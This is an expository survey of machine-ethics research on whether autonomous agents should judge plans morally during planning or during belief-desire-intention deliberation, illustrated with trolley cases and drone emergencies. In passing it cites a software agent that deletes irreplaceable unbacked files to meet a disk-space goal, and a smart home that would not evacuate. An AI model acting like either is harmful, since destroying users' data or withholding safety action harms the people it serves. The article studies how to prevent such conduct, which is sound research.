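# When an autonomous agent should check the morality of its plans: during planning or in belief-desire-intention deliberation

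## How planners and BDI agents decide what to do

An autonomous agent is a computer program, often one controlling a robot, vehicle or aircraft, that selects its own actions without waiting for instructions. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral constraints into such programs. An agent usually acts on a plan, a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, so its designer has to decide when the agent should check whether a plan is moral. Planners, the programs that construct plans, suit testing a plan against an ethical principle while it is being built. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a design that dates from the 1980s, make the ethical choice when they decide which goals to pursue and which of their available plans to commit to. Much of the disagreement over timing comes from differences in how these two kinds of program work.

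### Planning as search

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a given goal. Its input is a planning task with four parts. State variables describe the world, and each holds one value at a time. Actions change those values. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. The initial state assigns a value to every variable, and the goal specifies the values that some variables must have at the end. In a student paper on planning from the University of Freiburg, Benninger writes the task as the tuple Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s\*⟩, for variables, actions, initial state and goal.

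Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, use an automated factory as their test case, and a cut-down version of it makes a convenient example. A box arrives on a feed belt. It has to pass through a processing unit, which holds one box at a time, and leave on a deposit belt. Three actions are available:

- *Load* requires the box to be on the feed belt and the unit to be free. It puts the box in the unit.
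- *Process* requires the box to be in the unit. It makes the box processed.
- *Unload* requires the box to be in the unit. It puts the box on the deposit belt and frees the unit.

The goal is a processed box on the deposit belt. Only *load* is possible at the start, because the other two actions need a box in the unit. After loading, the planner has two branches to consider. If it unloads at once, the box reaches the deposit belt unprocessed, and no action brings it back, so that branch is dead. The other branch succeeds:

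| | Box is at | Box processed | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | feed belt | no | free |
| After *load* | unit | no | occupied |
| After *process* | unit | yes | occupied |
| After *unload* | deposit belt | yes | free |

Meneguzzi and colleagues define the general case with sets of facts. A state S is the set of facts that are true in it. An action a adds some facts and deletes others, so the next state is (S ∪ add(a)) − del(a). A plan solves the task if carrying out its actions in order leads to a state where the goal holds. Each action has a cost, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A solution is optimal if no other solution has a lower cost.

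This definition does not cover whether the goal is worth reaching or whether the agent does any damage on the way. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) observe that planning researchers had mostly looked for a plan that works or for the best one by such a measure. Machine ethicists had mostly formulated their principles for single actions, and the paper extends those principles to plans.

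Classical planning also assumes that the planner has complete information about the present state and that every action has exactly one possible outcome. These assumptions are tolerable in the factory but not on a public road.

### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent keeps three stores of data: beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it wants) and intentions (what it is committed to doing). These psychological words are labels for parts of a program. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, remark that the beliefs may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The agent usually also has a plan library, a collection of plans that a programmer wrote in advance.

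Each entry in the library is a plan rule with three parts. The trigger is the event to which the rule responds, the condition is what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable, and the body lists the steps. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give rules for a robot that searches collapsed buildings, which the program represents as a grid of squares, for buried survivors. Without the symbols that mark beliefs, one of the rules runs:

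```
+!leave : { at(X,Y), ~human(X,Y), ~area_empty, unchecked(X1,Y1) }
    <-  +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1)
```

The trigger, before the colon, is a new goal to leave the area. The condition is in braces, where a tilde means "does not believe that". It holds when the robot believes that it is on square (X,Y), does not believe that a human is there or that the whole area is empty, and believes that square (X1,Y1) is still unchecked. The body, after the arrow, has four steps. Three only update the robot's beliefs to record that the old square is empty, that the robot is no longer on it, and that the robot is on the new one. The fourth step moves the robot. The program records the new position slightly before the robot gets there. The robot does not search for a route through the grid. The rule can apply again as long as the goal remains, so the robot works through the squares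 one by one.

An interpreter, the program that runs the agent, applies such rules in a loop. Details differ from one BDI language to another, but the loop has roughly these steps:

1. *Perceive.* The agent collects what has happened since the last round: sensor readings, messages, new goals from a user.
2. *Update beliefs.* It revises its beliefs to match.
3. *Adopt a goal.* From the things it could pursue, it takes on one or more.
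4. *Find the applicable plans.* It picks out the rules whose trigger matches the goal or event and whose condition it believes to hold.
5. *Select one.* The body of that rule becomes an intention, or part of one.
6. *Execute a step,* and go back to the beginning.

A step in a plan may be an action, a change of belief or a subgoal. A subgoal needs a further plan, which the interpreter stacks on top of the plan that posted the subgoal (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020, *BDI Agent Architectures*). An intention is therefore a stack of partly executed plans. The agent perceives again after each step, so it can respond to an unexpected event in the middle of a plan. If a plan fails, many interpreters try another applicable rule for the same goal, and when none is left they go back to the goal above it.

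The fifth step matters most for an ethical choice between plans, but most BDI languages offer little support for it. According to de Silva and colleagues, many languages choose among applicable rules arbitrarily or in the order the rules appear in the program. To change this, a programmer more or less has to rewrite part of the interpreter. A few languages give the programmer more control. In JACK, for instance, when several rules apply, the system creates a special goal, and the programmer can write a further rule to handle it, which might choose the plan with the best record of success. Such a rule could also rank plans ethically.

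### Bratman's intentions and their use in programs

Classical planning goes back to the early 1970s, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built a planner called STRIPS. Planners still describe actions much as STRIPS did. The BDI agent came later, from philosophy. In a 1987 book, Michael Bratman argued that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Someone who merely wants to do something still has to weigh it against other wants, but once they intend to do it, they have settled the matter and can work out how.

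Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for an agent. They argued that an agent has to do two things that had been studied separately: find the means to a given end, as in planning research, and choose the best of a given set of alternatives, as in decision theory. It has to do both in limited time, since the world may change while it reasons.

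Bratman and colleagues' solution was to let an agent's existing plans reduce the reasoning it still has to do. A person who has decided to read a certain book today no longer needs to assess everything else she might do with the day, only whether to borrow the book or buy it. Her plan is partial because it settles the end but leaves the means open. Her plans also rule out some options. If she intends to spend all her cash at lunch, she cannot also intend to pay for the book in cash, though she can still intend to buy it with a credit card. In their design, a "compatibility filter" blocks options that conflict with the agent's plans before the agent spends time weighing them. A second mechanism can override the filter when something important enough turns up, and the agent then reconsiders what it had settled.

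Rao and Georgeff had to decide how often an agent should, in practice, reconsider its choices. Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. If the system recomputes its choice after every change in the wind, it spends its time computing and the world may change again before it finishes, but if it never recomputes, it may continue with a plan that can no longer work. They treat an intention as the stored result of the last choice, which the agent keeps until a condition for dropping it occurs. The part of OASIS that sequences arriving aircraft keeps to its schedule until it believes that all of them have landed in the planned order, or that the next one cannot make its assigned time. A change of wind that leaves every aircraft able to arrive on time does not trigger a new calculation, although classical decision theory would require one.

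Rao and Georgeff described an idealised version of the cycle, in which the agent generates options, deliberates about them and updates its intentions. They conceded that no program could run it as written, because the logical proofs it requires are not computable. Simplifications such as ready-made plans made a working system possible.

### New plans for a given goal, or a choice among old ones

A planner takes its goal as given and constructs a new plan, whereas a typical BDI agent weighs goals and selects among plans that a programmer wrote. Much of the argument about when to check a plan depends on this difference, though both descriptions are simplified.

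Weighing goals is more prominent in the theory than in the software. De Silva and colleagues report that most BDI languages provide no support for deliberating about whether to adopt a goal. The word "deliberation" is also used loosely. In Bratman's scheme, an agent deliberates about what to bring about and uses means-ends reasoning to decide how, so selecting a plan would count as means-ends reasoning. Agent programmers nevertheless call the whole loop the "deliberation cycle". An ethical check can belong to deliberation in this wider sense, which covers both adopting goals and selecting plans.

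A BDI agent can also use a planner. Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006) found that existing BDI systems either had no built-in way to plan ahead or had one that lacked a precise definition, and they gave such planning a formal basis. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, an unmanned-aircraft agent requests plans from an external planner when it has no plans left to try in its own library. GePetto, an agent developed by Meneguzzi and colleagues, has no plan library and always relies on a planner. They present it as a radical departure, though, and describe earlier interpreters as built around plan libraries, even where researchers had added planning.

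So the contrast describes usual practice and sets no limit on what a BDI agent can be. It still matters for ethics, because a programmer who writes a plan library can examine every plan before the agent runs and leave out the bad ones. In OASIS, for example, an aircraft might meet its arrival time in several ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave the aircraft agents only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. A programmer could leave out dangerous plans in the same way. A planner, however, creates a plan only when the agent needs it. The programmer can restrict the actions available, but any test of the finished plan has to be one that a machine can carry out.

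### Four places for an ethical check

Between a possible goal and a finished action there are four points at which an agent could apply an ethical test. Suppose that the rescue robot has found someone pinned under a slab:

| Point in time | Name of the check | What it tests | In the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal adoption | goal check | a goal, before the agent adopts it | whether to free this person now or go on looking for others |
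| Plan construction | planning-time check | a plan, while the planner builds it or as soon as it is finished | whether a sequence of lifts would bring rubble down on a second person |
| Plan selection | deliberation-time check | the available plans, compared with one another | whether lifting the slab or waiting for a second robot risks less harm |
| Execution | execution-time check | an action, just before or while the agent carries it out | whether the arm may lift while a rescuer's hand is under the slab |

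Researchers have placed the moral check at different stages. Lindner and colleagues judge plans by ethical principles during planning. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) also does this, weighing several moral theories, including an egoism that counts only the utility of one character, Hal, an altruism that counts only the wellbeing of another, Carla, and an absolute ban on stealing. Dennis and colleagues check plans when the agent is selecting one. They contrast this with the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and others designed for military unmanned aircraft, which evaluates a plan after the agent has chosen it and blocks it before execution if it is unethical. Such a governor can only block plans, whereas Dennis and colleagues want the agent to choose the least bad plan when every available plan does some wrong.

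Not every agent passes through all four points. A planner that receives its goal from a user and returns a single plan doesn't weigh goals or compare plans. A BDI agent with a fixed library constructs no plans while it runs. The whole table applies only to an agent that adopts its own goals, calls a planner for several candidate plans and then chooses among them. Even then, the order holds only for one goal at a time. A BDI agent may start carrying out a plan that still contains open subgoals. When it reaches one, it has to select a further plan, and by then its earlier actions have already changed the world.

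## The case for judging whole plans during planning

A moral test applied to one action at a time can reject a good plan because of a single bad step. For example, a maintenance robot in a care home might find a dangerous fault in the boiler. It could shut the boiler down, which would leave the rooms cold, and then repair and restart it. Suppose the home's score is 0 at the start, −2 while the heating is off, and 3 once the boiler runs safely. A rule against any action that makes things worse would stop the robot at the first step, and the faulty boiler would keep running. Judged by its final state, the plan raises the score from 0 to 3.

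Lindner and colleagues made this argument in 2019, and *Felix Lindner Publications* lists a journal version from 2020. They argued in utilitarian terms that a later gain may make up for an early loss, which an agent can see only by looking at the whole plan. Judging actions one at a time can also lead an agent to approve a bad plan. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, gives the example of the lever in the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram. Moving the lever does no immediate harm, but it leads to a death when the tram arrives.

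The argument works against a test that looks only at the next state. It doesn't apply to a test that looks further ahead, but such a test is in effect judging a plan. The argument also doesn't settle when to judge plans, because a BDI agent could also assess a complete plan from its library. A planner has the advantage that it can keep searching when a plan fails the test, whereas an agent with a fixed library may run out of plans.

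### Six principles for plans

To apply a moral principle, a program needs a specification of which actions and outcomes are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a utility function *u* to the planning task. It assigns every action and every fact a number that is negative if it is morally bad, zero if it is indifferent, and positive if it is good. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it. Lindner and colleagues also add exogenous events, which are changes that the agent does not cause. Each event happens automatically at fixed time steps if its preconditions hold.

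Let a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ be a plan's actions and sₙ its final state. A fact is harmful if its utility is below zero. The plan is permissible according to

- *deontology* if no action in it is bad in itself, so that u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action;
- *utilitarianism* if no reachable state is better than the final one, so that u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′;
- the *do-no-harm principle* if every harmful fact in sₙ would still hold at the end, whichever of its actions the agent had left out;
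- the *Asimovian principle*, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the harmful facts in sₙ;
- the *do-no-instrumental-harm principle* if no harmful fact in sₙ is a means to one of the agent's goals;
- the *principle of double effect* if it meets five conditions: it is permissible according to deontology, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, it is permissible according to the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, and u(sₙ) > 0.

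Utilitarianism compares the plan's outcome with every state the agent could reach, including those where the goal is not achieved. If the goal is not achieved in the best reachable state, no plan for that goal is permissible. The Asimovian principle is stricter than do-no-harm because it also covers harm the agent could prevent by taking other actions, not only harm it could avoid by leaving actions out.

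Where these definitions deal with consequences, they depend only on the final state. A harm that the agent undoes before the end doesn't count, so the cold rooms don't lower the boiler plan's utility. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to add a lasting fact if such a harm should count, for example "the residents were cold". If that fact had a utility of −2, the plan's final utility would fall from 3 to 1, which is still better than the 0 for doing nothing. At −4, the final utility would be −1, and utilitarianism would forbid the repair.

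The fifth condition of double effect is easy to meet here because the total value only has to be positive, whereas *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount. The total also includes good facts that the plan did not cause. If a modeller adds a hundred people asleep at home, each worth 1 for being alive, a plan that kills several people can still meet the condition.

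### Rerunning a plan without some of its parts

The do-no-harm principle depends on what would have happened if the agent had done less. The program tests this by replacing one or more actions with an empty action, rerunning the plan and checking whether the harm remains at the end. Removing an action may leave later ones without their preconditions. In the factory example, *process* and *unload* cannot run without *load*, so the program skips them too, and the run ends with the box still on the feed belt.

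A moral check of a whole plan has to consider leaving out every combination of its actions. For example, a robot might close a leaking gas tap and later open it again. Leaving out both actions would not have stopped the leak, but leaving out only the second would have. The plan is therefore impermissible, even though it leaves the house no worse than before.

To test whether a harm is a means to the goal, the program keeps the plan's actions but deletes the harmful effect from some of them. The harm is a means if at least one such deletion stops the plan from achieving the goal. Lindner and colleagues use two harmless examples to show that the program must again try every combination. In the first, a plan makes an object visible by turning on an electric light and lighting a candle. Deleting the effect "the room is lit" from only one action changes nothing, because the other still lights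 the room. The object stays dark only if the program deletes the effect from both. In the second, a plan presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting the effect of just one changes it. Each further action doubles the number of combinations, so such tests need a lot of computation.

### The two trolley cases

In the classical trolley problem, a tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Lindner and colleagues model this with four variables, for the one man, the five, the tram and the lever. An exogenous event called *advance* moves the tram onto the track that the lever selects at step 1 and kills whoever is there at step 2, so the bystander has to pull the lever at step 0. The model assigns a value of 1 to the one man being alive and −1 to his being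 dead, 5 and −5 to the same outcomes for the five together, and 0 to pulling the lever.

In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, where his body stops the tram but he dies. Here *advance* happens once, at step 1, and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The lives have the same utilities as before, but the push itself has a utility of −1.

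The agent's goal in both cases is that the five survive. If it acts, the final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and if it does not, 1 − 5 = −4. The −1 for pushing does not enter this sum, because a state's utility adds up facts and not actions. Yet the definitions give different verdicts:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
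| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

Under deontology, the two cases differ only in the value assigned to the action, which is 0 for pulling and −1 for pushing. Under utilitarianism, that value does not matter, and the agent must act in both cases because acting leads to the best available outcome, which has a value of 4. The initial state, in which everyone is alive, has a value of 6, but Lindner and colleagues do not count it as an alternative because the tram will advance whatever the agent does.

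Under the do-no-harm principle, the pull and the push are both impermissible because the one man would have lived if the agent had not acted. Doing nothing is permissible because the agent then has no action to leave out, so it cannot have caused the five deaths. Under the Asimovian principle, however, the agent has no permissible option, because it could have avoided the one death by doing nothing and the five deaths by acting.

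Whether a plan violates the do-no-instrumental-harm principle depends on how the five are saved. In the classical case, they survive because the tram has left their track, so they would still live if the man's death were deleted from the plan's effects. In the bridge case, deleting "dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves the man where he was and the tram kills the five, so his death is a means to the goal.

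The doctrine of double effect permits pulling the lever because the action is neutral, the goal is good and contains nothing bad, the death is a side effect, and the final state is worth more than 0. It forbids pushing the man because the action is bad in itself and his death is a means to the goal. These verdicts agree with a common intuition that the two cases differ. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues in which many participants made choices in line with the principle, whatever their ethical views. The study is evidence of what people find acceptable, which matters to a designer who wants a robot to behave acceptably, but it does not establish that the principle is right.

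Lindner and colleagues also use the distinction between means and side effects to criticise the BDI approach. They point out that the ranking Dennis and colleagues use to choose among plans does not separate harm used as a means from other harm.

### Constraints, moral costs and validation

A planner can follow ethical constraints set before the search, use moral penalties to guide the search, or check whether the finished plan is ethical.

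*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. To prevent this, the paper defines a constraint on plans, dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition. A plan satisfies the constraint if C stays true, at every step, of everything it was true of at the start. In the example, C is the condition that a file either exists or is on a backup tape.

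The planner tests every action against the constraints before adding it to the plan. If an action has a forbidden effect that was already true at the start, the planner can still add the action. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure the condition is false. It can also change the plan so the effect no longer breaks the constraint, in this case by copying the file to tape. If none of these options works, it rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

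A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders. Since it applies at every step, it could prevent the care-home robot from turning off the heating even for a minute. Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, *restore*, which would allow the repair. It has to hold again only when the plan ends, and the user's goal can override it. Both constraints are judged against the initial state, so neither would forbid the robot from reopening a gas tap that was leaking when it arrived. Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to a utility function because the planner then has to find only an acceptable plan, not the best one.

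Moral costs discourage the planner from harmful plans without forbidding them. Many planners use A\*, a search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial plan. It adds the cost so far, g, to an estimate of the cost still to come, h, and picks the lowest total. Benninger inserts a moral term for each point n in the search:

f(n) = g(n) + ω · g_moral(n) + h(n)

The moral term counts harmful facts that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of its earlier actions. ω is a weight greater than 1. The planner postpones a partial plan with avoidable harm instead of discarding it, because a later action may undo the harm.

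*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) attaches moral costs to actions instead. A large language model proposes rules for a task from general principles such as privacy or beneficence. The user corrects the rules and gives each ethical feature in them, such as dishonesty, a weight from 1 to 5. The system then turns the rules into action costs, which an ordinary planner uses to find a plan.

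Lindner and colleagues define validation procedures, which take a finished plan and an ethical principle and return a verdict. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) and *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) build on this work by expressing principles as logical formulas, which a program can also use to derive reasons for a verdict.

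Validation can only reject a plan, so an agent that relies on it also needs a way to find another. Benninger's planner uses moral costs to guide the search, validates each plan that reaches the goal, and resumes the search if the plan fails validation. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* works with policies, which specify an action for each state the agent may reach. It first collects the policies that no other policy improves on in one respect without being worse in another. It then selects the one least unacceptable under its moral theories and uses expected cost to break ties.

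### Ranking plans by values

With weighted costs, many small considerations can together outweigh a grave one. Ranking the values in a strict order avoids this. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how facts change over a sequence of states. G p means p holds at every step, and F p means it holds at some step. A plan either satisfies a formula or violates it.

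The agent's values form ranked sets Ω₁, Ω₂, and so on, with the most important first. To compare two plans, the program starts with Ω₁ and finds which values in that set each plan satisfies. If both satisfy the same ones, it moves on to Ω₂. At the first set where they differ, a plan ranks higher if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, the two are incomparable. Another version counts the satisfied values in each set, which makes any two plans comparable.

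Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's most important value is never to do anything dangerous (G ¬dangerous), and the next is never to annoy anyone (G ¬annoyed). Its two desires are to reach its destination and to get there without delay. No plan satisfies all four formulas, a situation the paper calls a moral conflict.

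The robot's choice depends on where its desires rank, which the paper calls the agent's degree of morality. For a routine delivery, they rank last. Away from the theatre, neither plan is dangerous, so the robot follows the ban on annoyance and asks. For an urgent delivery to surgery, the desires rank second, ahead of that ban. Both plans reach the destination, but only the horn avoids a delay, so the robot sounds it. Near the theatre, it would ask even when the delivery is urgent, because safety still ranks first. Grandi and colleagues recommend never ranking the desires first.

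This method has two advantages over judging plans only as permissible or impermissible. First, a formula such as G ¬dangerous applies to the whole course of the plan, so the modeller does not need a special fact to record a temporary harm. Second, when every plan violates something, the ranking still gives the agent at least one plan that no other beats, whereas the Asimovian principle permits none. The drawback is that a value is either satisfied or violated, so a delay of one minute counts the same as a delay of an hour unless the modeller writes separate formulas for them. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also assume a single agent in a known environment, where the effects of its actions are certain.

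### Plans that depend on other agents

Grandi, Lorini and Parker extended the method to several agents in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a paper for the 2023 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). A central planner that controls all the agents can compare joint plans, which contain a sequence of actions for each agent. Each joint plan leads to a single course of events, so the comparison works as it does for one agent.

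Their example is a childcare robot, Rob, that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The values, in order of importance, are that each child has at least one toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children have equally many. With two toys, Rob can satisfy all three values by giving one to each child. If there is only one toy, Rob can't satisfy them all and does best to give it to one child, leaving the other with nothing. If equality came first, Rob would do best to keep the toy.

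An agent that does not know what the others will do has a harder problem, because each of its plans may lead to many different outcomes. It could compare plans by their best or worst possible outcomes, but neither method always helps. In the worst case, Adam blocks all of Rob's moves while Beth moves toys in ways that violate as many values as possible. This can happen whatever Rob does, so all of Rob's plans rank equally. Comparing best cases fails when several agents share a bin that needs emptying. In the best case someone else empties it, so doing nothing ranks as high as emptying it.

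Grandi, Lorini and Parker therefore define the blame that an agent can anticipate. An agent is passively blameworthy if a value is violated and, given what the others do, the agent could have upheld it by acting differently. It is actively blameworthy if its plan ensures the violation whatever the others do, and some other joint plan would have upheld the value. An agent that leaves the bin full risks passive blame, which gives it a reason to empty the bin. Rob can avoid blame for theft by not taking toys, even if one of the children does. They do not define a full ordering of plans based on these kinds of blame, and they assume that all agents share the same values.

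Grandi, Lorini and Parker considered agent programming, the tradition to which BDI agents belong, but decided against it. They write that an agent following a program's rules needs far less computation, but nothing guarantees that its actions will be ideal. They also note that counting satisfied values level by level is equivalent to the ranking in Dennis and colleagues' BDI agent. The two approaches can therefore order plans in much the same way. However, temporal logic can express values about whole sequences of events, while Dennis and colleagues attribute each violation to a single action, though they can count repeated violations.

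### The modeller's part in the verdict

All these verdicts depend on judgements the modeller made in advance. Lindner and colleagues do not require those judgements to be consistent. A modeller may classify an action as good although all its effects are bad, because deontology judges actions apart from their effects. A critic could object that the program merely returns the modeller's opinion. For example, deontology forbids pushing the man only because the modeller entered −1 for the push, and would permit it if the value were 0.

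Double effect would still forbid the push after this change, since the man's death would remain a means. Apart from utilitarianism and the fifth condition of double effect, the definitions use only the sign of a number, so counting a death as −100 instead of −1 would not affect them. Utilitarianism does depend on the sizes. If the one man were worth 6 alive and −6 dead, pulling the lever would lead to a state worth −1 and doing nothing to a state worth 1, so the utilitarian verdict would be reversed.

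The choice of facts can matter as much as the numbers. The footbridge model uses a single fact, "dead on the track", to represent both the man's death and the obstacle his body forms. A modeller could reasonably have used two facts, "dead" and "on the track". If the program then deleted "dead" from the effects of the push, the man would still be on the track and stop the tram, so his death would not count as a means and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit the push.

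The input can also include intentions. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) discusses a smart home that applied the doctrine of double effect and would not evacuate. Its model has to specify which consequences each action is intended to have and how good or bad those consequences are.

The best answer to the critic is that any ethical check needs such input. A BDI agent that ranks its plans also relies on somebody's ranking. In a planner's model, the moral assumptions are at least explicit and separate from the principle that uses them, so people can dispute them and run the check again with different ones. Zhong and colleagues display the plan made with the ethical rules next to one made without them, so the user can see what the rules changed. However, users of their prototype need to read planning code, which limits who can dispute the assumptions. Lindner had earlier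 worked on HERA, a software library that applies several ethical principles to the same situation and can handle uncertainty about moral values.

This answers the charge that planning-time checks are especially arbitrary, but it does not show that their verdicts are correct. A plan is judged permissible given a particular model, and trying other numbers tests only the assumptions that the modeller thought to write down. It would not reveal that the model had combined two facts into one, or had left out a second man standing on the side track.

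## The case for judging plans when a BDI agent selects one

An agent can also put off the moral choice until it has several plans to compare. Dennis and colleagues took this approach in Ethan, a prototype BDI language for programming unmanned aircraft. In an emergency, an outside planner proposes routes and the agent picks the least bad one.

Dennis and colleagues were motivated by certification, the process by which an authority approves an aircraft for use. Authorities assume that a human pilot will obey the Rules of the Air but will break them if necessary to save a life. An aircraft without a pilot may need to behave similarly. The researchers drew their test cases from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

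### How Ethan selects a plan

Ethan extends an older BDI language, Gwendolen, and keeps the usual BDI cycle. The agent presumes that the plans in its library are ethical. It compares plans ethically only when no library plan applies, or when it has tried the applicable ones without success. Dennis and colleagues made four additions to the cycle:

1. The agent stores a set of ethical concerns. Each has a rank and a condition for when it applies.
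2. The agent records which plans it has used for the current goal and does not use them again for that goal.
3. When it has no plan left, it sends the goal and the relevant concerns to an outside planner. The planner returns new plans and labels each with the concerns it may violate.
4. The agent adds these plans to its library for that goal and selects the most ethical one.

Without the record of used plans, an aircraft that had failed to avoid a collision by turning right would turn right again, because the same rule would still apply.

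The prototype had no real planner. For each test case, the programmers wrote the planner's output, including the labels, into the code. The tests therefore cover how the agent chooses among labelled plans, but not whether a planner could find such plans or label them correctly.

In her lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes this design as ethical reasoning "as a fall back". She distinguishes systems that confine ethics to one component, which guides or constrains the rest, from systems that treat every decision as an ethical one. Confining ethics to emergencies keeps ordinary operation simple, but the agent can miss ethical problems in ordinary plans. Suppose a lawful right turn avoids an oncoming aircraft but takes the drone low over a crowd. The plan achieves its goal, so the agent never requests alternatives. Avoiding the crowd depends on the programmers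 having foreseen it when they wrote the plan library.

### The ethical policy and the plan order

A concern such as "do not harm people" is too general for an aircraft to apply directly. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore replace each general concern with concrete ones for each context, which in the prototype is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. They write a concrete concern as E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is an observable outcome that violates the general concern in that context, and i is the violation's rank, with higher ranks for worse violations.

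The ranked concerns form the ethical policy. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. Plan p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if

- S₂ contains a concern that ranks higher than every concern in S₁, or
- at some rank i, S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂, and at all higher ranks the concerns in the two sets match one for one.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical.

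This version corrects two points in the printed definition. S₂ appears twice in the first condition, so a concern in S₂ would have to rank higher than every concern in S₂, including itself, which is impossible. The second S₂ should evidently be S₁. Dennis supports this reading in her slides, where she compares the worst violation found only in one plan with the worst found only in the other.

The second condition, as printed, requires "exactly one" concern in S₂ for each higher-ranked concern in S₁. This leads to a contradiction when concerns share a rank. If one plan violates two concerns of rank 4, and another violates one of rank 4 and one of rank 3, each plan would be more ethical than the other. Matching the concerns one to one removes the contradiction. It also fits Grandi, Lorini and Parker's reading of the order as a level-by-level count of violations.

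The order does not reflect how serious or how likely a violation is. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand risk of hitting a person gets the same label as a plan that will almost certainly hit one. Programmers could define separate concerns for likely and unlikely collisions, but they would have to rank every one. Dennis lists how to treat risk and uncertainty among the open questions.

As with any ethical check, someone has to supply the ranks. Asking the people affected may not be enough, since Dennis and Michael Fisher later argued that collecting stakeholders' values does not guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct.

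### Three emergencies

In the first test case, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed into the area on the right. The policy ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft itself at 1, a collision with airport hardware at 2, a collision with people at 3 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 4. The planner returns three routes:

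| Route | What it puts at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | the aircraft itself, the runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | the aircraft itself, the member of staff | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | the manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left. The worst violation from turning left would have rank 2, compared with 3 for turning right and 4 for continuing, so the left turn is best under the first condition. Continuing would violate only one concern, but that concern has the highest rank.

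The program listing gives the same four ranks in reverse, from 4 for the aircraft itself to 1 for the manned aircraft. With those numbers, the plan order would send the aircraft straight on into the manned one. The ranks in the text produce the reported left turn, but they depart from the general policy that Dennis and colleagues propose, which treats damage to the aircraft itself as worse than damage to other property. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 would not change the agent's choice here.

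In the second case, the aircraft is cruising when an intruder approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent has no other plan and calls the planner. Breaking the right-turn rule has rank 2, and so does flying below 500 feet. Hitting objects on the ground has rank 3, and hitting another aircraft has rank 4. The planner offers three manoeuvres:

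- turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule (2)
- returning to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4)
- an emergency landing, which risks flying too low, hitting objects on the ground and hitting an aircraft (2, 3 and 4)

The agent turns left, and the intruder again matches its course. Both remaining plans risk a violation of rank 4, but the landing also risks one of rank 3, so the second condition favours returning to base, which succeeds.

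In the third case, the aircraft gets a low-fuel warning and can't find a safe landing site. The planner suggests a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. Hitting people has rank 5 in this context, which rules out the second field. The first field and the road both involve damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. The first field also risks hitting objects on the ground, which has rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

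### The reasons for waiting until selection

Judging plans at selection lets the agent use its current beliefs, including the phase of flight, what has broken and which plans it has already tried. In the intruder case, the agent could also respond to the failed left turn at once, because it still had the other two plans and their labels. A planner that returned only its best plan would have had to start again.

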